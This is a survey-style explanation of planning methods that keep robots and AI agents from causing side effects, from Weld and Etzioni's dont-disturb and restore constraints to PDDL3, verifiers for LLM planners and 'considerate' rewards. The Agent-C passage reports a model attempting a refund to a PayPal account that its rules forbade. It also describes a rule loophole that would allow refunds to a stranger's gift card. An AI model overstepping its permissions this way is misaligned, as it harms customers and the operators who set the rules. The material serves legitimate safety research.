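A designer can protect the vase by adding "vase intact" to the goal of the mug errand, but the owner will still want the vase intact when the robot has a different goal. Writing such wishes down once, in a list that applies to every goal, saves work. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, proposed two kinds of entry for such a list and explained how an ordinary planner could follow them.

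The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, but the paper's examples are more mundane. A construction robot repairs a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and spilled oil on a busy road. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks every state of the world and so could weigh any harm against any benefit. But the planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan. Making the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would also have taken too long. They settled for constraints that express less but fit easily into existing planning algorithms.

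### Dont-disturb and restore

A dont-disturb constraint is for changes the agent must never make. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the jth of n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Here C is a logical sentence such as "x is intact", θ replaces its variables with particular objects, and ⊨ means "entails". A single constraint can therefore cover many objects. With dont-disturb(intact(x)), the robot must not damage anything that was intact when it received its order.

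This is too strict for drawers, phones and doors, which the agent may need to use and can put back afterwards. For these, Weld and Etzioni define restore(C), which looks only at the final state Wₙ and makes an exception for the goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

Both definitions start from the initial state, so the agent does not have to fix what was already wrong. Suppose the rule is that other users must not be able to read any of Gore's files, and one file is already readable. The agent may leave that file alone, but it must not make any others readable. Likewise, it does not have to tidy up after other people.

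Referring to the initial state also keeps the constraints from contradicting each other. Ordinary constraints can conflict, for instance if one requires every door to be closed and another requires the fire door to be open. No program can decide in every case whether a set of such constraints, written in first-order logic, is consistent. But dont-disturb constraints only require facts that hold at the start to go on holding. Those facts are all true together in the initial state, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every constraint. It may still be impossible to satisfy them all and reach the goal.

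Weld and Etzioni give the example dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which they interpret as a ban on changing any instance of P. Taken literally, their definition means the constraint forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. Separate constraints on P(x) and ¬P(x) have the intended effect and are compatible.

Dont-disturb takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over restore. The software agent should therefore refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable documents, but it should carry out an order even if it must leave one file uncompressed. The formula for restore is stricter than this second example, because it allows a violation only when the goal itself contradicts the fact, as "door open" contradicts "door closed". In practice the planner follows the example, because it gives up any cleanup it can't achieve.

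### Checking each action

The planner builds a plan by looking for actions that achieve the goal, then for actions that achieve the preconditions of those actions, and so on. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect with each dont-disturb constraint. A function called *violation* returns the condition under which the effect would make the constraint false. If the effect makes P false and the constraint is "P or Q", the function returns ¬Q, because the constraint survives as long as Q is true. A result of "false" means there is no possible conflict, and "true" means the action always breaks the constraint. Unless the result is "false", the planner has to use one of four repairs:

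1. Disavow: if the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner can add the action. Deleting a temporary file that the plan itself created is harmless in this sense, since the file did not exist at the start.
2. Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner adds the subgoal of making that condition false when the action runs. If driving past the table broke the vase only when the robot's arm was extended, the robot would first have to fold its arm.
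3. Evade: the planner adds subgoals that keep the violation condition from being true after the action.
4. Refuse: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

The disk-space example uses the constraint

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

which requires every document f to exist on disk or on a backup tape. To free space, the planner considers deleting *paper.tex*. This would make "*paper.tex* is a file" false, so the violation condition is that *paper.tex* is not on tape. The planner can't disavow the effect, because the file existed at the start, and it can't confront it, because deletion removes the file unconditionally. It can evade the violation by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise, it has to refuse and find another way to free the space.

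The test takes little computation, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the number of terms in the constraint. Its influence on the search as a whole is harder to predict. Each refusal leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed up planning, but the planner may also have to search for a much longer plan and might never stop.

### Cleaning up afterwards

Weld and Etzioni handle restore constraints in two phases. The planner first ignores them and finds a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies the dont-disturb constraints. It then applies the same violation test to the restore constraints. If an action undoes a fact that was true at the start, the planner adds that fact as a cleanup goal and tries to extend the plan to achieve it. If it runs out of ways to achieve one cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. The planner also tests the new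 actions, because cleaning one thing can dirty another, as when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor.

This method can miss a tidy plan because the first phase chooses actions without considering the mess they make. Suppose actions X and Y would both achieve the goal, but only X makes a mess, which no other action can clean up. If the first phase chooses X, the second phase fails. The planner could reconsider X, but it might then have to search every possible way of reaching the goal.

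Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they investigated. They point out that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and conjecture that the planner can usually achieve cleanup goals one at a time, without undoing earlier ones. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them can compress them again.

In the mug errand, breaking the vase cannot be reversed, so the choice of constraint matters. Under dont-disturb(vase intact), driving past the table always violates the constraint. None of the first three repairs applies, so the planner rejects the action, which rules out plan A and leaves plan B as the shortest. If the list also contains restore(door closed), the second phase adds "door closed" as a cleanup goal because plan B opens the door, then appends a step that closes it, producing plan C.

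The constraint restore(vase intact) would not stop the planner from breaking the vase, even though nobody can mend it. The first phase ignores restore constraints, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan picks plan A. The second phase then finds no way to mend the vase and abandons that cleanup goal.

| List | Plans that satisfy it | Plan the robot carries out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | A, B, C | A |
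| dont-disturb(vase intact) | B, C | B |
| dont-disturb(vase intact), restore(door closed) | C | C |
| restore(vase intact), restore(door closed) | C | A |
| dont-disturb(vase intact), dont-disturb(door closed) | none | none |

In the fourth row, plan C satisfies the whole list, but the robot still breaks the vase. A designer can avoid this by using dont-disturb for anything the robot can't repair, but the designer must then know which changes the robot can reverse.

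### Constraints and preferences in PDDL3

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for describing planning problems to a program. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended it with conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. "Always" expresses maintenance goals, which must hold in every state. In one of the paper's examples, a fragile block can never have anything on top of it. "At end" expresses ordinary achievement goals, and "sometime-before" requires one condition to have held at some point before another does. Such rules can go in the file that describes the available actions, so that a legal requirement or operating procedure applies to every problem that uses the file.

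Unlike dont-disturb, an "always" constraint must also hold in the initial state. Suppose a fragile block must always have nothing on it, but something is already there when planning begins. No plan is valid, not even one that starts by lifting the object off. A dont-disturb constraint would not restrict what happens to that block. An author who knows the initial state can reproduce dont-disturb by writing an "always" constraint for each protected fact that is true at the start, and can reproduce restore by writing "at end" constraints for facts the goal does not contradict. However, the author must write a new list whenever the initial state changes.

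The choice of operator can also change what a rule protects. In the disk example, "sometime-before" could require a document to have been on tape before the agent deletes it. The agent could satisfy this by copying the document to tape, erasing the tape and then deleting the original. An "always" constraint that the document must be on disk or tape rules this out.

PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called preferences, which a valid plan may violate for a penalty. Suppose the errand has two preferences, that the vase is always intact and that the door is closed at the end. If violating them adds penalties of a and b, and each step adds 1, the totals are 4 + a for plan A, 6 + b for plan B and 7 for plan C. Plan C has the lowest total only if a is more than 3 and b is more than 1. These thresholds depend on the building. If plan C took 30 steps, a would have to exceed 26 for plan C to beat plan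 A.

Gerevini and Long recognise this difficulty. For a preference to take priority over the length of a plan, the penalty for violating it must exceed any time that violating it could save, and whoever sets the penalty may not know how much that could be. Gerevini and Long suggest replacing the time t in the total with 1 − 1/t, which always stays below 1. With a penalty of 1 for each violated preference, plan A then scores 1.75, plan B about 1.83 and plan C about 0.86. Plan C has the lowest total, and a longer detour would not change that.

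It also matters whether one preference covers a whole group or each member has its own. In one PDDL3 example, a single preference that all tourists visit Paris counts as one violation no matter how many miss it, whereas separate preferences count each tourist who does. Similarly, if a single preference says that all ten vases in a room should stay intact, a planner that has to break one can break the other nine without further penalty. With ten separate preferences, each broken vase counts. However, PDDL3 does not measure how badly a plan violates a preference, so a hairline crack and a shattered vase can count the same.

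### Temporal logic and uncertain actions

The operators in PDDL3 come from linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states. LTL allows one operator inside another, which PDDL3.0 does not, so an LTL rule can require, for example, that any truck reaching the depot waits there until someone has loaded it. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and real time, so a rule could require a robot to stay at least 30 centimetres from the vase throughout its journey. *EvoPlan* (2026) uses both constraints on the plan and rules of this kind on measurements of a wheeled robot and its surroundings. A distance rule can protect the vase even if the action model fails to predict that driving past will break it, provided the sensors detect the vase.

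Few robot owners can write temporal logic, so researchers use programs to translate plain language into it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that manipulate objects, warns that if the translation is wrong, the planner will pursue the wrong task. Checking the formula's grammar does not detect this mistake, since a grammatical formula can still protect the wrong vase.

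Weld and Etzioni assumed that every action has a predictable result. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, relax this assumption in an extension of a planner called Tumato. The specification's author gives each action one intended result and any number of alternative results that could realistically occur. The planner relies only on the intended results to reach the goal, but considers all the results when checking safety. It also returns an action for every state the robot might be in, so the robot doesn't have to stop and replan when something goes wrong. In the original Tumato, the specification's author had to find and forbid each dangerous combination of state and action. The extension lets the author describe the unsafe states directly, and the planner works out which actions could lead to them.

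This caution can leave the robot with no safe action. In one example, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid whose outer cells are unsafe because they might lie next to stairs. When the robot moves right, it may also drift up or down. Moving right is safe from the starting cell, but after a drift to the row above or below, moving right again could take the robot into an outer cell. In many other cells, no action is safe. Tumato requires a safe action for every state, so it returns nothing for the whole problem unless the designer adds assumptions that rule those cells out. A designer who specifies many safety conditions may therefore also have to list situations that are assumed not to arise.

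### Listing what may change

All these lists name what the designer wants to protect, so anything the designer forgets remains unprotected. Whitelisting instead lists the changes the agent may make and penalizes all others. A forgotten vase is then safe, because "intact to broken" isn't on the list, as long as the agent's model includes the vase and predicts that it will break. If the designer forgets to list an acceptable change, the agent misses an opportunity rather than causing damage.

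Each entry on a whitelist allows a change in one direction only. The list can include "broken to intact" without "intact to broken", so the agent can mend things but not break them. Entries can also combine in ways the designer did not intend. If the list allows the robot to move paper from the desk to the bin, and to shred paper that is in the bin, the robot can move a contract from the desk to the bin and then shred it.

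In the errand, suppose the whitelist contains only movements of the robot and the mug and use of the battery, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each unlisted change it makes. Plan A gets a penalty of 1 for breaking the vase, and plan B gets 1 for opening the door. Plan C gets 2 because it opens the door and closes it again. Counting every change therefore ranks plan C last, even though it leaves the vase intact and the door closed. If the planner then chooses between A and B by number of steps, the robot breaks the vase. If the designer adds both door movements to the whitelist, plans B and C have no penalty, and the planner chooses B because it is shorter. The robot then spares the vase but leaves the door open, so the designer still needs a restore constraint for the door.

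If unlisted changes are forbidden, the original whitelist allows no plan. The same would happen whenever a task required a harmless action the designer hadn't foreseen, such as sliding a chair aside. A robot in a new building would face many such cases, so the list has to grow, and people have to tell the robot which additions are acceptable.

Whitelists also depend on how the agent describes changes. If it tracks only what kind of object each thing is, wiping a hard drive doesn't count as a change, because the hard drive is still a hard drive. The penalty may also cover changes that other people cause, which would give the agent a reason to stop a colleague from opening the door.

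Weld and Etzioni foresaw a related difficulty with agents that also prevent harm by others. They suggested adding an argument to each constraint to specify whose actions it covers: the agent's own, those of a particular person, or everyone's. An agent that tidies up after everyone might put things away while people are still using them, because it doesn't know what they are trying to do. It might also neglect useful work to keep checking for dangers it could prevent, which Weld and Etzioni expected users to find extremely annoying.

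### Constraints around a language model

Classical planners can enforce these constraints while they search, but the search can take too long. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two classical planners 48 block-stacking problems of increasing complexity and up to 300 seconds for each. One planner solved 45.8% of them and the other 27.1%, while the language model GPT-5.2 solved them all. But a language model has no built-in check that its plan obeys the constraints, so researchers combine it with a verifier, a program that simulates the plan and tests every condition.

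In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a verifier both to train small language models and to check their plans. The models had to stack blocks, ferry cars, carry objects with grippers, and tighten nuts with spanners. Each problem included a PDDL3 constraint, such as a requirement that one nut be tight before another. The researchers kept a problem only if the constraint ruled out the plan a classical planner had found without it but left another plan possible.

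This selection mattered. Xu and colleagues trained two models and tested both on problems that stated their constraints. The first was trained on plans for problems without constraints. Of its 200 test plans, 35 reached the goal, and 28 of those broke a constraint. The second was trained on an equal number of problems in which the constraint changed the plan. It produced 119 plans that reached the goal, and only one broke a constraint.

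Three models of different sizes solved between 70.5% and 76.0% of the problems after further training that used the verifier's results as rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31.0%, but they had no training on these tasks and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Most of their plans failed because an action's preconditions did not hold. Hardly any counted as safety violations, but the verifier tests preconditions before safety and stops at the first failure, so it never checked most of their plans for safety.

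The verifier can also send a rejected plan back to the model for repair, with an explanation of the error. Up to three rounds of repair raised one trained model's success rate from 74.0% to 77.5%, and the system accepted only plans that had passed every check. On a different set of problems, Fan and colleagues used repair to raise the success rate from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without repair, giving their model the problem in plain language instead of PDDL3 lowered its success rate from 95.5% to 84.0% and raised the share of plans that broke a safety constraint from 0.5% to 4.0%.

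In *SLoSa*'s tests on a real robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 of 30 plans from the best version of the small model. The arm completed 14 of the accepted plans. The other five failed because the arm placed a block imprecisely or could not reach the top of the stack. Those plans were correct for the blocks and arm that the model described, so the verifier was right to accept them.

*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system that checks intermediate plans while a language model is still reasoning. The system stops the language model once it has found a valid plan, before further reasoning can replace that plan with an invalid one. According to the paper, the system's guarantee does not cover facts missing from the planning model, mistakes in matching symbols to objects, or failures of perception and movement. The same limits apply to Weld and Etzioni's planner.

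Software agents avoid some of these physical problems. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system called Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent acts by calling tools, such as functions that look up an order or issue a refund. One rule is that it must confirm who the customer is before looking up the order. Before each call runs, Agent-C checks it against the earlier calls and the current data. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the language model generate another.

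Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and GPT-5's from 83.7% to 100%. The share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. A task counted as complete only if the agent also followed the rules, so these figures don't show how many more customers got what they asked for. They do show that blocking forbidden calls need not make an agent less useful by this measure. Telling the agent the rules was not enough to make it follow them. In one test without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

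The refund rule also shows how a formal version can differ from the original. The shop's policy requires a gift card already in the customer's account. The condition that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. An agent could therefore meet this condition while sending a refund to a stranger's gift card, unless another rule or the refund tool prevented it.

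### Resources and incomplete information

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that they raised more questions than they answered. The first was whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm at all. They also asked how an agent could make trade-offs without the heavy computation that utility functions require. Resources are a particular problem because some goals legitimately use them up. A dont-disturb constraint on a battery level of 100 would keep the robot in the errand from moving. Gerevini and Long's language can set a minimum, such as requiring a rover's energy to always stay above 5 units, but a robot could obey that rule and still waste most of its charge.

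Weld and Etzioni suggested a third kind of constraint for this, min-consume, which requires the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. The planner may then have to compare every plan that reaches the goal, which they had hoped to avoid. Min-consume can also conflict with tidiness. Plan C uses one more point of battery than plan B to close the door, and somebody has to decide whether closing it is worth the extra battery.

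They considered it most important to relax the assumptions that the agent knows everything about the initial state and that only the agent changes the world. Their definitions protect a fact only if the description of the initial state entails it. If the robot has never seen the room it is about to drive into, its description may not entail that a vase there is intact. A literal reading of dont-disturb(intact(x)) then leaves that vase unprotected, even though the list covers every intact object.

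## Planning for the fewest changes and the least harm to others

A planner can protect facts that nobody listed if it prefers plans that leave the world much as it was. For classical planning, Klassen and colleagues define a distance between states and look for a plan that reaches the goal while keeping the last state as close as possible to the first. The designer doesn't have to list everything the plan should preserve, such as an unbroken vase, but the model must still have a fluent for it.

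### Counting changed fluents

The simplest distance is a count. A fluent side effect is a fluent whose value at the end of the plan differs from its value at the start, although the goal did not ask for the change. If I is the set of fluents true at the start, G the goal and s the final state, the number of fluent side effects is

|s \ (I ∪ G)| + |I \ s|

The first term counts fluents that became true without being in the goal, and the second counts fluents that became false. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan that reaches the goal has a lower count.

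Leave the battery out of the mug errand and treat the mug's move as the requested change. Plan A then has a count of 1 for the vase, plan B has 1 for the door, and plan C has 0. The planner returns plan C, though nobody mentioned the vase or the door. (In strict STRIPS notation, "mug on table" is a separate fluent that the goal does not name, so every plan has one more side effect and the ranking stays the same.)

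Now suppose plan C is unavailable because the robot can't close the door behind it. Plans A and B tie at 1, and a planner that breaks ties by choosing the shorter plan will choose A, which destroys the vase. The count also depends on how the model divides the world into fluents. If the model had separate fluents for "door open" and "door closed" but only one for the vase, plan B would score 2 and the planner would choose plan A without needing a tie-break. Klassen and colleagues note that a designer can give some fluents more weight than others, but the designer would still have to think of the vase to give it more weight.

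Some side effects, such as the use of charge in the errand, occur in every plan that reaches the goal. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith call these necessary, and call those that a different plan might avoid discretionary. They also point out that the final state may not show what happened during the plan. If someone leaves the house door open while shopping and closes it on their return, nothing has changed by the end, but burglars could have entered in the meantime. They suggest measuring the distance from the initial state after every step and adding up the results, either as the main criterion or to choose between plans with equally good final states.

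Using this sum as the main criterion can lead to the wrong plan. Suppose plan A has four steps and breaks the vase at the third, while plan C has seven steps and the door is open at the end of three of them. Counting only the vase and the door, plan A has a total of 2 and plan C has 3. Plan A gets the lower total because the sum leaves out the time the vase stays broken after the plan ends. Using the sum only to break ties avoids this problem.

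### Turning the count into costs

Many existing planners can find the cheapest plan when actions have costs. Klassen and colleagues therefore translate, or compile, the search for a fluent-preserving plan into an ordinary planning problem with costs:

1. The original actions cost nothing, but the planner can use them only before a new action called *end*.
2. The precondition of *end* is the original goal.
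3. After *end*, the planner must note every fluent that is not in the goal. Each has two bookkeeping actions. One is free and requires the fluent to have its initial value. The other costs 1 and requires the value to have changed.
4. The new goal is that *end* has happened and the planner has noted every fluent.

The planner can't avoid a penalty it has incurred, because only one of the two bookkeeping actions is possible for each fluent. After plan A, recording the vase adds a penalty of 1 and recording the door adds none. After plan B the reverse holds, and after plan C neither adds a penalty. The optimal plan for the new problem therefore begins with a fluent-preserving plan for the old one. The robot carries out only the steps before *end*.

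A planner that can note the fluents in any order can waste a lot of time, because 20 fluents have more than two quintillion orders. Klassen and colleagues fix one order in advance, following earlier work by Keyder and Geffner on optional goals.

Since the original actions have zero cost, a plan with a thousand steps and no side effects beats a plan with four steps and one side effect. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original action costs and adds a penalty, ω, for each fluent that differs between the initial and final states. In one example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Two plans are equally short, but only one returns the truck to its starting point, which is useful if that is the depot. Adding "truck at depot" to the goal would work here, but in a large problem nobody knows beforehand which facts a plan can preserve, and requiring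 too many makes the problem unsolvable, which a penalty never does.

In the errand, this charge works like the PDDL3 preferences with both penalties set to ω. So if each step adds 1 to a plan's total, plan C has the lowest total only if ω is more than 3.

The exact method is slow. Pozanco and colleagues tried it on 1,847 benchmark problems, with a half-hour limit for each. Their planner solved 948 of the original problems but at most 138 of the compiled ones. The published compilation lets the planner check the fluents in any order, which may explain part of the slowdown.

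They also tested an approximation that adds a penalty of ω to an action for every fluent the action sets to something other than its initial value. With this method the planner solved up to 893 problems, usually in about the same time as the originals. But the penalty remains even if a later action restores the initial value. In the errand, opening the door adds ω whether or not the planner closes it afterwards. Not counting the mug's own move, the totals are 4 + ω for plan A, 6 + ω for plan B and 7 + ω for plan C, so the planner prefers plan A for every value of ω.

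On the small problems it could solve, the exact method found a less disruptive plan than ordinary planning in 10% of cases with the lowest weight and 37% with the highest. In the rest, the lowest-cost plan already changed as little as possible. When a less disruptive plan exists, the gain can be large. For one satellite problem, the ordinary plan had a cost of 9 and changed 8 fluents, while the exact method with the highest weight found a plan that had a cost of 12 and changed 3.

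### Goals and routines that a plan blocks

Counting changed fluents treats all changes alike, but people usually mind a change because it stops them from doing something. Klassen and colleagues therefore consider the other people, robots or animals in the same environment. They assume that the robot carries out its whole plan before another agent acts, like roommates who take turns cooking in a shared kitchen.

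A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have reached a certain goal before the plan but can't afterwards. To score a plan π, the designer supplies a set H of pairs, each consisting of a goal g and an agent i, and a weight w for each pair. The score is

Σ w(g, i) · [agent i cannot reach g after π]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If each weight is the probability that agent i will be the next to act and will want g, the plan with the lowest score is the one least likely to block the next agent. The designer can also use weights to express how important it is to keep an option open, even one that nobody is likely to take.

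A policy side effect occurs if an agent's usual routine for reaching its goal would have worked before the robot's plan but fails afterwards, even if the agent could still reach the goal another way. The score has the same form, with a pair for each goal and routine. Any plan that makes a goal unreachable also makes every routine for reaching it fail.

Suppose two people come in after the errand. A colleague wants to put flowers in the vase, and a guard wants the lights off and the door closed for the night. The guard's routine is to switch off the lights and leave, without checking the door. With all weights at 1, the scores are:

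| | Changed fluents | Blocked goals | Blocked routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plan C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan B blocks no goal because the guard can close the door, but it makes the guard's routine fail. If plan C is unavailable, a planner that minimises blocked goals chooses plan B and spares the vase. Counting fluents gives a planner no reason to do so. Minimising blocked routines again produces a tie unless the designer gives the flowers more weight.

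The designer must now list things people may want to do, instead of facts that must stay true. One entry can protect many things, including some the designer didn't think of. If a roommate may want to cook dinner, the robot has a reason to keep the stove, the pans and the water supply usable. But the definition of a blocked goal is lenient. If the colleague can still reach the vase, the goal counts as preserved, even if the route is much longer. Klassen and colleagues mention a stricter variant that would count such losses of quality, but do not develop it.

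### Letting the other agents try

To minimise blocked routines, the compilation uses bookkeeping actions for routines instead of fluents. The planner works backwards from each goal to find what must be true for the remaining steps of the routine to succeed. For example, the guard needs the lights off and the door closed at the end, so the door must already be closed before the guard switches off the lights. The planner can note the routine without penalty if the whole routine, or any final part of it, would still work. Otherwise, the penalty is the routine's weight.

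Blocked goals are harder to detect because the other agent may use any sequence of its own actions. Once the robot's goal is true, an action called *clone* copies the value of every fluent. The planner then acts as one of the other agents and searches for actions that reach that agent's goal. If it finds them, it records the goal without a penalty. Otherwise, it adds the goal's weight as a penalty. It then resets the fluents to the copied values and tries the next goal. All of this is simulated during the search, but the planner has to solve one extra planning problem for every goal on the list.

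### Oil, beavers and floor tiles

Klassen and colleagues' main test problem is the Canadian wildlife domain, in which a robot truck has to drive across a grid to a factory. It leaks oil into every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells.

| What the planner minimises | Changed fluents | Blocked routines | Blocked goals | Planning time |
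|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (standard planning) | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed fluents | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked routines | – | 1 | – | 6.5 s |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 | 38.0 s |

Reducing the number of changed fluents from 17 to 13 did not help the animals, because every clean cell counts the same wherever it is. A planner that knew the animals' goals cleaned the cells they needed. One goal remained blocked because, as Klassen and McIlraith explain, keeping all three goals achievable would take four clean cells. The times of 0.5 and 38 seconds indicate the difficulty only roughly, because Klassen and colleagues had to use a different planner for the blocked-goals compilation. The planner used for the other methods did not support a feature that this compilation needs.

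They also adapted three domains from planning competitions: Zenotravel, in which aircraft carry passengers; Floortile, in which robots paint floor tiles; and Storage, in which hoists move crates. Together with the wildlife problem, this made ten distinct problems, in which other agents had 27 goals and 52 routines. Standard plans blocked 6 goals and 40 routines, while plans with the fewest changed fluents blocked 4 and 33. Plans that minimised blocked goals blocked only one goal, and plans that minimised blocked routines blocked 11 routines. Most of the standard plans blocked no goals, so the evidence for protecting goals comes from three problems, one of which the researchers invented for the purpose.

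A plan with fewer side effects can do more harm to other agents. In the floortile-a problem, the standard plan had 6 fluent side effects and left both of the other agents' goals reachable. The plan with the fewest fluent side effects had 2, but it blocked one of those goals. One change can matter more than several others. For example, a robot that takes the only key to a room may hinder people more than one that moves six chairs.

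The methods also slow down when a model contains objects irrelevant to the task. Klassen and colleagues took one storage problem and added one, then two, duplicates of every object except the agents. Standard planning took 0.4 seconds each time. Finding the plan with the fewest changed fluents took 7.0 seconds with no duplicates, 44.0 with one and 163.5 with two, and compiling the problem beforehand went from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds. An ordinary kitchen has far more irrelevant objects than these problems did. The program listed every possible action for every combination of objects, and the researchers expect a smarter method to help.

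### After the next agent

The score covers only what the next agent can do, and Klassen and colleagues mention in their slides that it ignores the effects the other agents may have on each other. If the robot leaves one egg in the fridge and two roommates each want an omelette, the planner tests their goals separately and finds that each can be achieved. The score is therefore 0, even though the egg is only enough for one of them.

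Another assumption is that no one else acts while the robot is working. If the truck cleans up its oil before the plan ends, the score is the same even if an animal needed to cross before then. These assumptions simplify the calculation and may suit a robot that cleans an office at night, but not one that works among people.

Klassen and colleagues warn that a list of goals to protect might also lead a robot to disrupt the environment more than it otherwise would. It might block goals that nobody listed in order to keep the listed ones reachable. For example, it might prop open a fire door because two coworkers on the list need the corridor. Someone could also use the same techniques to find plans that deliberately restrict what others can do. Planning researchers study a related problem in which one player tries to make another's plan take as much effort as possible.

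In these experiments, the researchers wrote the other agents' goals by hand. In their position paper, Klassen and colleagues suggest that a system could learn such goals from data and, during execution, track the side effects that have occurred or might occur. They also call for planning benchmarks designed to expose safety problems, like those that exist for reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that include other people's

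In reinforcement learning an agent learns a policy from rewards, and the size of a loss can count as well as whether a goal is blocked. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent a bonus when it finishes. The bonus depends on how much reward others can expect to collect from then on:

α · Σ P(V) · V(s)

Here s is the final state. Each V is a value function, which gives the total future reward another agent can expect from a state, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. α, which Alamdari and colleagues call a caring coefficient, sets how much these rewards count compared with the acting agent's own.

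Suppose each step of the errand reduces the robot's reward by 1, later rewards count in full, and one colleague comes in afterwards. The colleague loses 10 if the vase is broken and 1 if the door is open, because closing it takes a step. The robot's totals, apart from a fixed reward for delivery, are −4 − 10α for plan A, −6 − α for plan B and −7 for plan C. Plan A is best if α is below 2/9, plan B is best between 2/9 and 1, and plan C is best above 1. Unlike a count of fluents, this reward can distinguish a broken vase from an open door, but someone has to know how much the colleague would lose from each.

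Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, comparing it with an ordinary reward and with a method based only on how well the robot itself could do the next task. The table shows the extra steps the robot took and, after the semicolon, the extra steps the next person needed.

| Task | Ordinary reward | Robot considers itself | Robot considers others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0; cannot finish | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
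| Peanut | 0; cannot finish | 1; cannot finish | 2; 0 |
| Salt | 0; cannot finish | 1; 1 | 1; 0 |
| Cookies | 0; 0 | 1; −2 | 1; −2 |

In the salad task, the robot has to close the fridge to keep the remaining food from spoiling, and any robot that expects to cook there again has reason to do so. In the peanut task, the next person has an allergy. A robot that imagines itself as the next cook only cleans the kitchen, which takes one step, while a robot that considers that person takes two steps to disinfect it. In the salt task, a tall robot that considers only itself puts the salt on a shelf that a shorter person takes longer to reach.

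In the cookie task, the bonus also rewards the robot for helping. The robot doesn't need the oven but turns it on for the next person, saving them two steps. A designer who wants the robot to avoid harm without doing extra work for others can replace V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. The robot then gains nothing by making others better off than they were at the start. Another version uses only the lowest V, so that the robot attends to whoever might fare worst.

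An agent behaves differently depending on how it takes others' rewards into account. In one simulation, six agents want to play with a doll, and the first to use it decides where to leave it. If that agent considers the average of the others' rewards, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it considers the lowest reward, it chooses a spot that keeps the farthest agent as close to the doll as possible. If it is penalised only for harm, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make things worse for one agent.

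An agent that cares too much about others can make the group worse off. In a simulated workshop with one key, an agent that did not care about others (α = 0) left with the key, so the next agent could not make anything. With a small α, the agent returned the key and lost little or no reward. With a large α, it fetched extra materials for the next agent, and the two agents' average reward fell. In another simulation, an agent that cared ten times as much about a neighbour's flowers as about its own reward built a fence, which reduced its reward by 50. The fence protected the garden but forced a third agent to take a longer route.

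Adding up people's rewards assumes they are on the same scale. If one person's losses are in the thousands and another's are in single digits, the robot will mostly serve the first person, and it is hard to choose weights that correct for this. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest giving more weight to those with lower expected rewards, or having members of a group vote on a shared value function. They offer no new experiments, so how well either would work is still unknown.

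The bonus can also give an agent a reason never to finish. An agent that has made a mess is penalized only at the end, which it can postpone indefinitely. Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will finish if every step lowers its total reward, later rewards count in full, and some policy is certain to finish. The errand as calculated above meets these conditions.

### What people know and believe

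A robot can do harm without damaging anything if it leaves people with false beliefs. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title to mean unrequested changes to what others know or believe. If a robot moves the plates while nobody is watching, people are left with a false belief about where they are. If it changes a password, people who knew the password no longer do. True beliefs can also be harmful, as when an assistant tells someone who doesn't know there is a pandemic that the shopping centre is open.

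Klassen and colleagues make the value function depend on what a person has observed as well as on the state. In a simulated kitchen, a robot cooks with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. The person who comes next didn't watch the robot and can't see into closed cupboards.

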